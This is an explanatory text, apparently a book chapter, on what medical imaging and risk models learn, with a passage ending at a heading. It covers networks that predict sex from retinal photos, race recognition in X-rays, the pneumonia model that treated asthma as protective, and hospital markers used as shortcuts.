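The researchers, most of them at Google, trained the network on photographs from 284,335 people: 48,101 British volunteers in the UK Biobank and 236,234 patients of EyePACS, a service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. They tested it on 12,026 other UK Biobank volunteers and 999 other EyePACS patients. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both groups. For age, the average error was 3.3 years in the British group and 3.4 in the other. Guessing the average age for everyone would have produced average errors of 7.1 and 8.5 years.

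Other predictions were weaker. The network predicted current smoking with an AUC of 0.71. Its average error for systolic blood pressure was 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg from guessing the average for every patient. For body mass index, it did barely better than that kind of guess.

The medical purpose was to predict heart disease. A model trained to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within five years had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a European risk calculator that uses facts such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Only 105 people in the test group had such an event, so the model's true AUC could plausibly be from 0.65 to 0.74. *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, a 2025 study of people with type 2 diabetes, reported an AUC of 0.69 for events over ten years.

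Adding the photograph to SCORE left the AUC at 0.72. Age alone reached 0.66. The simplest explanation is that the model mostly got from the photograph what a doctor can learn by asking the patient's age and measuring blood pressure. The photograph could still help when a patient's other data are missing. Poplin and colleagues mention an American registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had all the data needed for a ten-year risk score.

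### Why the result can be checked

Researchers can check a network's predictions of sex from retinal scans without knowing how male and female retinas differ. They compare the predictions with the records of thousands of patients whose scans were not used to train the network.

Even these records contain a few errors. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), who had genetic data for the UK Biobank volunteers, report in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that the recorded sex and the genetic sex differed for one photograph in their test set. Their model predicted the genetic sex. That could be luck, but the case shows how good a reference standard is available here.

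The high score proves that the photographs contain something that distinguishes men from women, but not that it is in the retina. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, collected the guesses circulating among eye doctors. Most concerned anatomy, such as the thickness of the optic nerve head or the layout of the vessels, but one half-serious suggestion was that the network had picked up traces of mascara or eyelashes. A network that relied on mascara could score just as well, because checking its answers against the patients' known sex catches wrong answers but not right answers reached for an irrelevant reason.

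Poplin and colleagues thought their predictions would probably carry over to other data because the results agreed in two test groups. But each group came from the same source as part of the training data, so both tests were forms of internal validation. Later studies give better support. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs (2024)* reports an AUC of 0.93 for sex, from left and right eyes alike. *The German National Cohort*, published in September 2026, describes models trained on a large new German collection that predict age, sex and blood pressure about as well as the earlier ones. Because the findings have been repeated with new models and new data, they are unlikely to depend on one project's camera.

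Poplin and colleagues looked for the source of the signal using heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image said to have influenced the answer most. They showed the maps to three ophthalmologists who did not know what each one was meant to explain. For sex, the doctors agreed that 78% of the maps highlighted the optic disc, 71% highlighted the blood vessels, and half also highlighted areas with no particular feature.

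However, the researchers made the heatmaps with separate, smaller and less accurate models, one for each prediction, rather than with the network that had scored 0.97. That network had 22 million parameters, and the results averaged ten copies of it. The small models may have relied on the same cues as the large ones, but the paper does not establish this. A heatmap also shows only where a cue lies, and the reliability of such maps is disputed even when they come from the model they are meant to explain.

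### What happened in other hospitals

Korot's team of clinicians built their model with an automated service from Google, without writing any code. They trained it on 173,819 UK Biobank photographs, and it reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on other photographs from the same project. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where the camera was a different model and many patients had eye disease.

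The model was right for 85.4% of the 144 photographs without disease at the fovea, almost as often as in UK Biobank, but for only 69.4% of the 108 with foveal disease. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the patients' diseases, and little from the new camera and hospital.

Korot and colleagues took this as a sign that the fovea matters for telling the sexes apart. That inference is reasonable, though a diseased eye can differ from a healthy one in many other places. Their model also kept much of its accuracy on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read, classifying 77.0% of them correctly.

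Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained a network on unselected photographs from the university eye clinic in Bern, including poor images, odd angles and every kind of disease. Its AUC for sex was 0.80. The team then sorted 260 of the predictions by hand. The network was right for 145 of the 206 images (70%) in which the optic disc and macula were visible, but for only 25 of the 54 in which they were not, which is no better than guessing. With only 54 images, the team could have missed a weak signal elsewhere in the eye, but the result counts against mascara as the explanation, because traces of it would not disappear along with the optic disc.

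The Bern researchers did much better with optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the layers of the retina in depth. With a full set of slices through the eye, the AUC was 0.90, rising to 0.95 for healthy eyes. The heatmaps for these scans highlighted the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina, which earlier studies had found to be thicker in men. So networks may use different sex differences in different types of scan.

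### Looking for features that people can measure

Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues at Kagoshima University in Japan tried to explain the result with conventional statistics. In 2020 they measured features that eye doctors already knew how to describe, such as the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it, and put them into a regression, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can read. They reported an accuracy of 77.9% in young adults.

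That accuracy sounds close to the networks', but the study had only 112 participants, 76 of them men, so calling everybody a man would have been right 68% of the time. A later version of the model is more convincing. It used 42 measurements from 1,653 healthy eyes of people over 40 on the Japanese island of Kumejima, with nearly equal numbers of men and women, and was right 80.4% of the time. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) summarises the differences the models found. Women's optic discs are more oval, their vessels run closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc is greener. The measurements predicted sex less well in young children, which would fit an influence of sex hormones, although nobody has tested that directly.

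A regression of this sort shows that men's and women's retinas differ in ways that people can measure, but not that a neural network relies on those differences. In a reply to the 2020 study, Dieck and colleagues trained a network on UK Biobank photographs to an accuracy of 82.9%. They then covered small parts of each picture with a grey square, moving it across the whole image. If covering a spot changed the network's score sharply, something at that spot mattered to its prediction. In 120 pictures, covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in about 80%, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half.

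They used these maps to choose what to test. They drew boxes around the disc and the fovea in 15,000 pictures, but the sizes of the boxes and the distances between them overlapped too much in men and women to tell the sexes apart.

The researchers also tested a genetic explanation. In each cell of a typical woman's body, one of the two X chromosomes shuts down at random, which could leave a patchwork pattern among the light-sensitive cells of her retina. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so lack this pattern. If the network relied on the pattern, it should have trouble recognising these women as female. It classified 33 of 36 photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the hypothesis. Researchers can test other guesses about an opaque model in the same way, by finding cases in which the proposed cue is missing but the label stays the same.

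The confirmed feature was the angle between certain vessels near the optic disc, which Yamashita's group had also found. Dieck and colleagues found no difference in colour, but they had evened out the colour in the photographs before training, so their network had little chance to use it. Two networks with the same task can thus depend on partly different cues because their training photographs were processed differently.

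Knowing the vessel angle did not help people much. Dieck and colleagues' online quiz explained the rule, gave 50 practice images with feedback and then tested people on 50 more. About 210 people finished it. They averaged 54%, and ophthalmologists did no better than the others. The best reached around 70%, still well short of the network.

### Hypotheses from the network, tests on people

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia made a more systematic attempt in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). Working in four phases, they drew hypotheses from the pictures that explanation tools produce and tested those hypotheses on photographs the network had never processed.

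Researchers first trained a network to predict sex from photographs of healthy eyes only, so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. As a control, they trained an identical network on randomly shuffled labels, and it did no better than chance.

To get ideas about what the network might be using, the researchers next made heatmaps and had a program alter photographs step by step to make the network's "male" or "female" score as high as possible. Pictures altered towards "male" gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and the optic disc became sharper. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 statements that could be checked by measurement, for example that men's vessels have more branches or that the region around the disc is darker in men.

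They then measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs and found significant differences between men and women in nine. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs, and five still differed significantly after they corrected for the number of tests. Men had longer vessels in total, more branches, more branching points, more vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter of the retina and a darker area around the disc.

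The last phase was necessary. In the 100 photographs, the size of the optic disc differed between the sexes by 0.71 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), a large effect. In the 400, it differed by only 0.12, which could be chance. The differences that held up on the new data were also smaller. The difference in branching points, for example, fell from 0.98 to 0.30 standard deviations. If the team had stopped after the third phase, it would have reported nine findings, including four that failed on new data, and overstated the strength of all nine.

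Two of the five hypotheses only just passed the significance test. The 500 photographs in the last two phases appear to come from 367 people, so some people contributed photographs of both eyes, which are not independent evidence. The evidence for those two hypotheses is therefore weaker than the phrase "five verified hypotheses" suggests.

The researchers also checked whether people could learn the features. They recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. In each trial, participants saw one man's and one woman's photograph side by side and picked the man's. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists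 scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

The AUC measures how often the network would pick the man from a pair, so these scores can be compared directly with its 0.66 and 0.73. People had learned to roughly match the lower of those results. But no group practised with feedback alone, without hearing about the features, so it's unclear from the experiment how much the presentation contributed.

A rough calculation suggests that practice may have mattered. If a feature differs between two groups by d standard deviations, and follows a bell curve in each, then

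AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. For branching points, d is 0.30 and the AUC is 0.58, so this feature alone picks the man from a pair 58% of the time. It is a weak cue like the 25 in the earlier voting example. When features are independent, the squares of their differences add up:

d² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + ...

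The five verified features together give a d of about 0.55 and an AUC of 0.65. The true values should be lower, because three of the features measure almost the same thing, the amount of branching. Yet people reached 66% accuracy. They may have judged the vessels better than the measuring software did, or learned other cues from the practice pairs that neither they nor the researchers could name.

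### How much is still unexplained

The network that Delavari's team studied had an AUC of at most 0.73, while Poplin's had 0.97. The obvious reason for the gap is that Delavari's network was trained on 3,306 photographs and Poplin's on about 1.8 million. The gap also means that the five features came from a model that had learned only part of what there is to learn. Ipek Oruç, who led the research, told Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that the distance between 66% and perfect accuracy indicates differences that nobody has discovered yet.

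Papers in this field often misstate the gap between networks and measurements that people can name, because they confuse accuracy with AUC. Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4% accuracy with an AI accuracy of 97%, but 0.97 was Poplin's AUC, which is not the share of right answers. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the accuracy at the best threshold is Φ(d/2). An AUC of 0.97 requires a d of 2.66, which gives an accuracy of about 91%. The same calculation turns Korot's AUC of 0.93 into 85%, close to the 86.5% his team measured. Predictions from 42 measurements that people can name are therefore about 80% accurate, compared with about 91% for the best network and 50% for guessing. The gap is real but much smaller than the one between 80% and 97%. It is also only approximate, because the studies used different eyes and Yamashita's group worked with healthy ones whose features were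 clear enough to measure.

The rest may come from many slight differences in shape, colour and texture rather than one striking sign. By the same formula, it would take about 79 independent features, each as strong as the number of branching points, to reach a d of 2.66.

Recent work has produced more hypotheses than explanations. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify the sex of patients whose retinas had been damaged by diabetes. They matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, and two versions of the network reached AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. Heatmaps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. In healthy eyes, the maps had looked alike for both sexes. The researchers suggest that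 the disease may progress differently in women and men, with swelling of the macula more likely in women, but they say the maps do not show which features produced the pattern. They have not yet tested this idea with the third and fourth phases of their own method, which eliminated nine of the 14 earlier hypotheses.

Yamashita's group has tried to use its model medically by treating its output as a scale from masculine to feminine. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more "feminine" retinas than other women. But when the group analyzed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was related to the score. Only 27 of the women had diabetes, and the group made many comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

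### Race in X-rays

Poplin's network also inferred patients' recorded ethnicity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with the records was 0.60 in the British group and 0.75 in the EyePACS group. This result attracted less attention than the network's prediction of sex, perhaps because the back of the eye varies in pigment and doctors could imagine how the network might use that. Nobody had a comparable explanation for how a model could do the same from chest X-rays.

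Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The AUCs were 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. The networks stayed accurate on data from other hospitals. Radiologists know of no sign in a chest X-ray that would let them predict a patient's race.

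Self-reported race correlates with income, neighbourhood, medical care and choice of hospital, so a network has many more ways to predict it than to predict sex. The researchers tried to rule some of these out. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The diseases in a patient's record reached 0.61, as did breast density for the mammograms. To test bone density, the team capped the brightest parts of the X-rays, which removes most of the information about bone density, and the networks still predicted race well.

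The researchers also damaged the images with filters. One filter removes fine detail and leaves a blur of light and dark areas. Another removes the broad areas and leaves only edges and texture. Networks could still predict race over a wide range of either kind of damage, even from images that people could no longer recognise as X-rays. The information about race was also not confined to one part of the body. It would therefore be hard to erase by cropping or blurring without also erasing the signs of disease.

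Testing confounders one at a time cannot rule out their combined effect, because weak cues add up. About 45 independent cues, each as strong as the disease record, would together give an AUC of 0.97 by the formula used for the retina. Gichoya and colleagues showed that none of the confounders they tested was enough on its own to explain the models' performance. Many small differences, some in the body and some in how hospitals take X-rays, would fit their results.

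In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, William Lotter (2024) used two widely used collections of X-rays and varied technical properties of the images, such as the contrast and how much of the body was in view. The predictions of race changed with these properties. In the hospitals' data, some technical conditions were more common for one racial group than another, so a network could learn to associate them with race. This accounts for some of the signal, but Lotter does not claim that it accounts for all of it.

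Retinal models may have a similar weakness. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, found that networks for diagnosing eye disease appear sensitive to the scale of the photograph and the position of the retina within the frame. Both depend on the camera and the person using it. On one public collection, a model that used only vessel measurements was right 91.1% of the time, as often as a large pretrained network. Nobody has shown that sex prediction depends on scale or position, but the finding is a reason to repeat the sex studies with controls for both.

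### When the cue leads to unequal errors

A model that predicts race has no medical use, but one trained to find disease could also infer a patient's race, sex or age, and this could affect its diagnosis. No doctor would be able to tell from the image that this had happened. Race or age would then act as a shortcut, as the marks of a particular hospital can.

A model that uses a patient's group to estimate the risk of disease can make unequal errors, as an invented example shows. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 30% of patients in group A and 10% in group B have a certain lung disease. Two patients, one from each group, have the same faint shadow on their scans, which is four times as common in sick people as in healthy ones. The odds of disease are 4 × 30/70 for the patient in group A, a probability of 63%, and 4 × 10/90 for the patient in group B, a probability of 31%. If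 the hospital flags everyone above 50%, the first patient is flagged and the second is passed as healthy. Sick people in group B are therefore more likely to be missed, even though both probabilities are correct for that hospital.

If the model is then used at a hospital where the disease affects 30% of both groups, the second patient's true probability is 63%, but the model still gives 31%. Its use of background information was defensible in the original setting, but here it leads the model to underestimate the probability of disease in one group.

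Real models show such gaps. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that chest X-ray models more often labelled sick patients healthy if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Biased labels or fewer training examples from these groups could also cause such gaps, so the gaps alone do not prove that the models used race or sex as a cue.

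Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined that link in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models with different methods and settings, and also studied skin and eye images. They froze the part of each model that turns an image into internal numbers and tested how well a simple classifier could recover the patient's race, sex or age from those numbers. Then they compared each model's error rates between groups. Models from which the classifier could better recover a patient's group tended to have larger gaps in error rates. This is a correlation across models, but it is what one would expect if the demographic cues were affecting the diagnoses.

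The researchers also tried to correct the problem with several families of methods. One gives extra weight in training to the group for which the model does worst. Another penalises the model whenever a second network can predict the patient's group from the model's internal numbers. On new patients from the original source, these methods could close much of the gap between groups with little loss of overall accuracy.

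The improvement often disappeared on X-rays from other hospitals. A model that had been among the fairest at the hospital where it was trained could be among the less fair elsewhere. One possible reason is that the right threshold for each group depends on how common the disease is in that group and how clearly it appears on the hospital's images, and both can differ between hospitals. In the invented example, suppose the first hospital lowers the threshold for group B until the model misses the same share of sick people in both groups. At the next hospital, the model may miss a larger share in one group than in the other with the same thresholds.

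Yang and colleagues found that the models most likely to remain fair in new places were those that encoded the least about patients' demographics. Choosing a model on this basis worked better than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap where it was trained. Lotter's results suggest something similar. When he adjusted a disease model for technical differences between images, without using patients' race, the racial gap in missed diagnoses shrank.

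Both approaches can be used without knowing what a network detects when it recognises race, but they require a record of each patient's group and a trustworthy diagnosis to compare with the model's answer. A hospital that wants to know whether a purchased model is fair has to collect these for its own patients. It can't rely on the overall AUC, which can stay the same while errors move from one group to another.

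## A pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

A model can be dangerous even when every label it learned from is correct. In the best-known example, from the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could use the predictions to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs less and is more comfortable. The most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients because a different, readable model had learned from the data that asthma lowers the risk of death.

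### The models of the 1990s

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals. Each record contained 46 facts, such as the patient's age, temperature and blood test results, and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. The researchers trained the models to predict these deaths using the records of 9,847 patients, and tested them on the other 4,352.

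The researchers wanted to find patients who could safely stay at home, so they had each model select those most likely to survive and counted how many of them died. When about 30% of the patients were selected, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, whichever model was used. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, although the neural network had about 600 weights and the smallest model used nine facts and ten numbers. Another model, logistic regression, uses a formula to convert a weighted sum of the facts into a probability. The researchers estimated that comparing it reliably with any of the other models would take at least 27,000 patients, and in some cases more than two million.

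The network seemed to do much better on a second set of data. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data from 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had been treated at home. The models predicted whether a patient would die within 30 days, have a severe complication, or enter intensive care after an emergency such as respiratory failure. The network's AUC was 0.863, compared with 0.774 for logistic regression.

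That gap exaggerates the network's advantage over readable models. A set of 35 if-then rules reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network's score. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when the researchers trained it on 800 patients, but got worse when they used all 1,601 training patients. They suspected the method for choosing its variables was the cause.

### The asthma rule

The project's rule-learning program produced rules that anyone could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient younger than 23 whose blood oxygen is above a certain level is at low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned from one of the datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely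 to die than other pneumonia patients.

Doctors believe that asthma raises the risk of death from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project's neural networks, explains why the data showed the opposite. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than average.

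Caruana and colleagues don't say how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and the rule doesn't appear in the project's papers of 1995, 1997 and 2005. But the pattern is real. The 2015 team found it again when they trained a new kind of model on the 14,199 records. It is less certain that intensive care explains the pattern, since asthma patients may also have come to hospital sooner than others. Either way, they would have survived because of prompt care, which they would lose if they were sent home.

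The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to deal with asthma alone, such as leaving asthma patients out of the training data. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death. Nobody could check this by reading the network's weights. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It also treated asthma as protective, but a person could correct that by changing one number.

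### Why the test score could not reveal the fault

The models estimated each patient's risk of death given the care that similar patients had received, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know their risk of dying at home. Cooper and colleagues stated in 1997 that they assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, as Ambrosino and colleagues had assumed two years earlier. This assumption is reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with a mild infection, but not for a patient whose risk is low because of intensive care.

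An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be.

| Invented example | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Risk of death at home | 30% | 12% |
| Care received | intensive care | ordinary ward |
| Risk of death with that care | 6% | 10% |
| Deaths in the records | 60 | 900 |

A model trained on these records correctly learns that 6% of asthma patients and 10% of the others died. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, it sends home all the asthma patients and nobody else. About 300 of them will die instead of 60.

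Suppose the developers had held back 3,000 of these patients to test the model, including 300 with asthma. The model predicts 18 deaths among the 300, which matches the actual number because these patients had also been in intensive care. A safer model that predicted the risk asthma patients would face at home would predict 90 deaths and look badly wrong. The dangerous model also does better on AUC. Ranking the patients by asthma alone gives an AUC of 0.52 if asthma is treated as the lower risk, and 0.48, which is worse than guessing, if it is treated as the higher risk, as it should be for patients at home.

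External validation would not reveal the problem if the other hospitals also sent asthma patients to intensive care. The pattern appeared in data on 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Photographs from another clinic can expose a model that relies on rulers in the images, but the asthma pattern holds wherever doctors treat asthma patients aggressively. It fails only when doctors start using the model to decide who gets treated.

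The 2005 study included patients treated at home, but it could not fully solve this problem. Under the threshold Cooper and colleagues chose, 394 of the 686 test patients would have been sent home, of whom five (1.3%) had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, of whom five (1.8%) had a bad outcome. The network seemed able to keep more people out of hospital at no extra risk, and the researchers estimated that it could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States.

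But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, so nobody knows what would have happened to them at home. The study's other figures imply that three of these 132 (2.3%) had a bad outcome despite hospital care, compared with two of the 262 (0.8%) whom both the doctors and the network would have treated at home. Five cases are too few to show that the doctors had noticed a danger the network missed, but they show how much the estimate depended on assuming that hospital care made no difference to these patients.

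Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would answer the question directly, but it would be unethical because some very ill people would be sent home. In 1997 Cooper's team suggested randomising doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model, and comparing how their patients fared. Such a trial measures what happens when doctors act on predictions, which a model's score on old records cannot show. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of roughly this kind with 1,743 pneumonia patients. In that trial, giving doctors the output of a model that predicted mortality reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being.

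### A model made of curves

Caruana and his colleagues returned to the pneumonia data in 2015 because they thought a new kind of readable model could match the accuracy of opaque ones. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Theirs also included terms for pairs of inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of death, where p is the patient's chance of dying. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. In the new model, the training program finds the shape of each curve from the data. It fits the single curves first and then looks for pairs that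 improve the prediction. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs, which, with the 46 single curves, gave the model 56 terms.

The horizontal axis of each curve shows the patient's value, and the vertical axis shows the number of points it contributes. Positive points raise the risk and negative points lower it. Each patient starts at about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of death. The age curve gives −0.27 points below age 50, zero at about 70 and +0.35 at 86. An 86-year-old with no other points therefore has a total of −1.85, or a 14% chance of dying. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the chance to about 30% or more.

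The curves also revealed oddities in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Whoever coded the data had entered zero for both normal and missing heart rates. Another curve gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded blood urea test, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. So doctors' decisions had affected the inputs as well as the outcomes. If a hospital began testing everyone, a missing result would no longer suggest that a patient had looked healthy.

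The asthma term lowered the predicted risk of death, as in the 1990s. An expert can delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a term does not change the average prediction, because the training program centres every term on zero. But an expert who redraws the term cannot learn from the data how high the new value should be, since the data include no asthma patients treated at home. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain may also need attention. They lowered the predicted risk too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

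The model lost little or no accuracy by being readable. Its AUC on the pneumonia data was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s network's AUC had been about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the same data, which would put it at roughly 0.86. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves, since the AUC was still 0.854 without the pairs.

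The team also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home, using 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 inputs. The new model again matched the best opaque one, with an AUC of 0.78, but it had more than 4,000 terms, which gives it the same problem as the spam filter with a million word counts. A doctor can sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's risk and read the top few, though up to about 100 may matter for that patient.

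### Rudin's case against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues from results like these that developers should use a model people can read when a decision can seriously harm someone. She defines an interpretable model as one whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or fits what is known about the subject. For example, the model might have only a few terms, or its predicted risk might be allowed only to rise with age.

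She first argues that opaque models often have no advantage in accuracy. When inputs are already meaningful, as age and blood pressure are, she finds little difference between complicated and simple methods. In her own work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Much larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and in the end her most accurate models were simple ones.

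She also objects to keeping the opaque model and adding a post hoc explanation. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model, and any other explanation would give the doctor some wrong information.

People often know something that a model does not take into account, but they cannot adjust its score sensibly without knowing what went into it. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Complicated models also give people more chances to enter something wrong. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if 1% of entries contain a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. Yet Rudin reports that three short rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as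 COMPAS does.

COMPAS is a trade secret, however, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it is too complicated to understand. This makes it better evidence for Rudin's case against secret models than for her case against neural networks. The pneumonia studies are better evidence on neural networks because the researchers had full access to the models and data. They mostly support Rudin, since a readable model performed nearly as well as the network on both datasets.

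In her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, Rudin has not found a case where an opaque model was necessary, but she does not rule one out. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, they cannot know how much accuracy they would lose by using one.

### What readability cannot settle

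Rudin's argument about accuracy is weakest for images. A doctor can interpret a curve for age but not one for the brightness of a single pixel, because the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and a lung in another. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought large gains in accuracy for images, but maintains that developers can build some kinds of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. One approach is to have the network compare parts of a new image with parts of earlier cases and show the closest matches, so that the doctor can judge whether they make sense. But the network still determines what counts as similar, and a doctor who sees two similar shadows may not realise that the network matched the scanner's noise.

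Another approach is to turn the image into named measurements and put them into a readable model. In retinal images, vessel measurements alone matched a large network at diagnosing eye disease in Li and colleagues' 2026 study, but Yamashita's measurements predict sex less well than the best network. Whether a readable model can match a neural network seems to depend on whether somebody has already worked out what to measure, and nobody has done that for the signs of race in chest X-rays. The software that takes the measurements can also be a neural network, in which case only the last step is readable.

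A model with readable inputs may still not describe causes. Caruana's model contained the same asthma error as the older ones, and he and his colleagues warn against interpreting its curves as causal. Adding or removing one input can change the curves of related inputs. The model's risk of death also jumps slightly at age 67, which might reflect retirement or a change of health insurance, or might be an accident of the data.

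People can also miss errors in a model that they are able to read. The 1990s team had readable models but did not recognise that chronic lung disease and chest pain posed the same problem as asthma. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes than people who used the same model as a black box, apparently because seeing the workings gave them too much information to take in.

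Supporters of interpretable models can reply that a visible error can at least be found later. Caruana and his colleagues spotted the two suspicious terms some twenty years later, in the same data, by looking through the curves. The 1990s project also suggests a compromise, since the team learned of a probable fault in the neural networks from a readable model. Developers could train a readable model alongside an opaque one to look for faults in the data, even if they intend to use the opaque one. But this would reveal only the patterns that the readable model can represent, and the Pittsburgh team was worried about the patterns it can't.

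Doctors could tell that the asthma term was wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they have no such knowledge about a jump in risk at 67. If they edit the model by deleting every term that surprises them, they will remove any discoveries along with the errors. An editor reviewing AlphaGo's moves might well have removed move 37. To tell a discovery from an artefact of treatment, researchers need evidence about what happens to similar patients who receive different care.

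## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital instead of the disease

Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays for training a pneumonia model. The first hospital treats very ill patients, and 400 of its X-rays show pneumonia, compared with 40 from the second. Technicians place a left or right marker in the corner of each X-ray, and each hospital has its own style of marker. A model could ignore the lungs and use the marker to give every X-ray from the first hospital a high pneumonia score and every X-ray from the second a low one.

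The pooled data contain 440 sick patients and 1,560 healthy ones, which makes 686,400 pairs to compare for the AUC, with each tie counting as half.

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Sick patient's score | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Second hospital | 384,000 | higher | 384,000 |
| First hospital | First hospital | 240,000 | the same | 120,000 |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 38,400 | the same | 19,200 |
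| Second hospital | First hospital | 24,000 | lower | 0 |

The last column adds up to 523,200, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. Within either hospital, everybody has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

Testing on held-out data from the same two hospitals cannot show that this model recognises the hospital instead of the disease. If the developers set aside a random fifth of the X-rays for testing, they will have about 80 sick and 120 healthy patients from the first hospital, and 8 sick and 192 healthy from the second. The proportions are the same as before, so the AUC is again 0.76, and a larger test set would only make that figure more precise. Calculating the AUC separately for each hospital would reveal the problem. But a model could just as well recognise the ward or the scanner, and developers can only split the data by things they have thought of and recorded.

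### Why training picks up the marker

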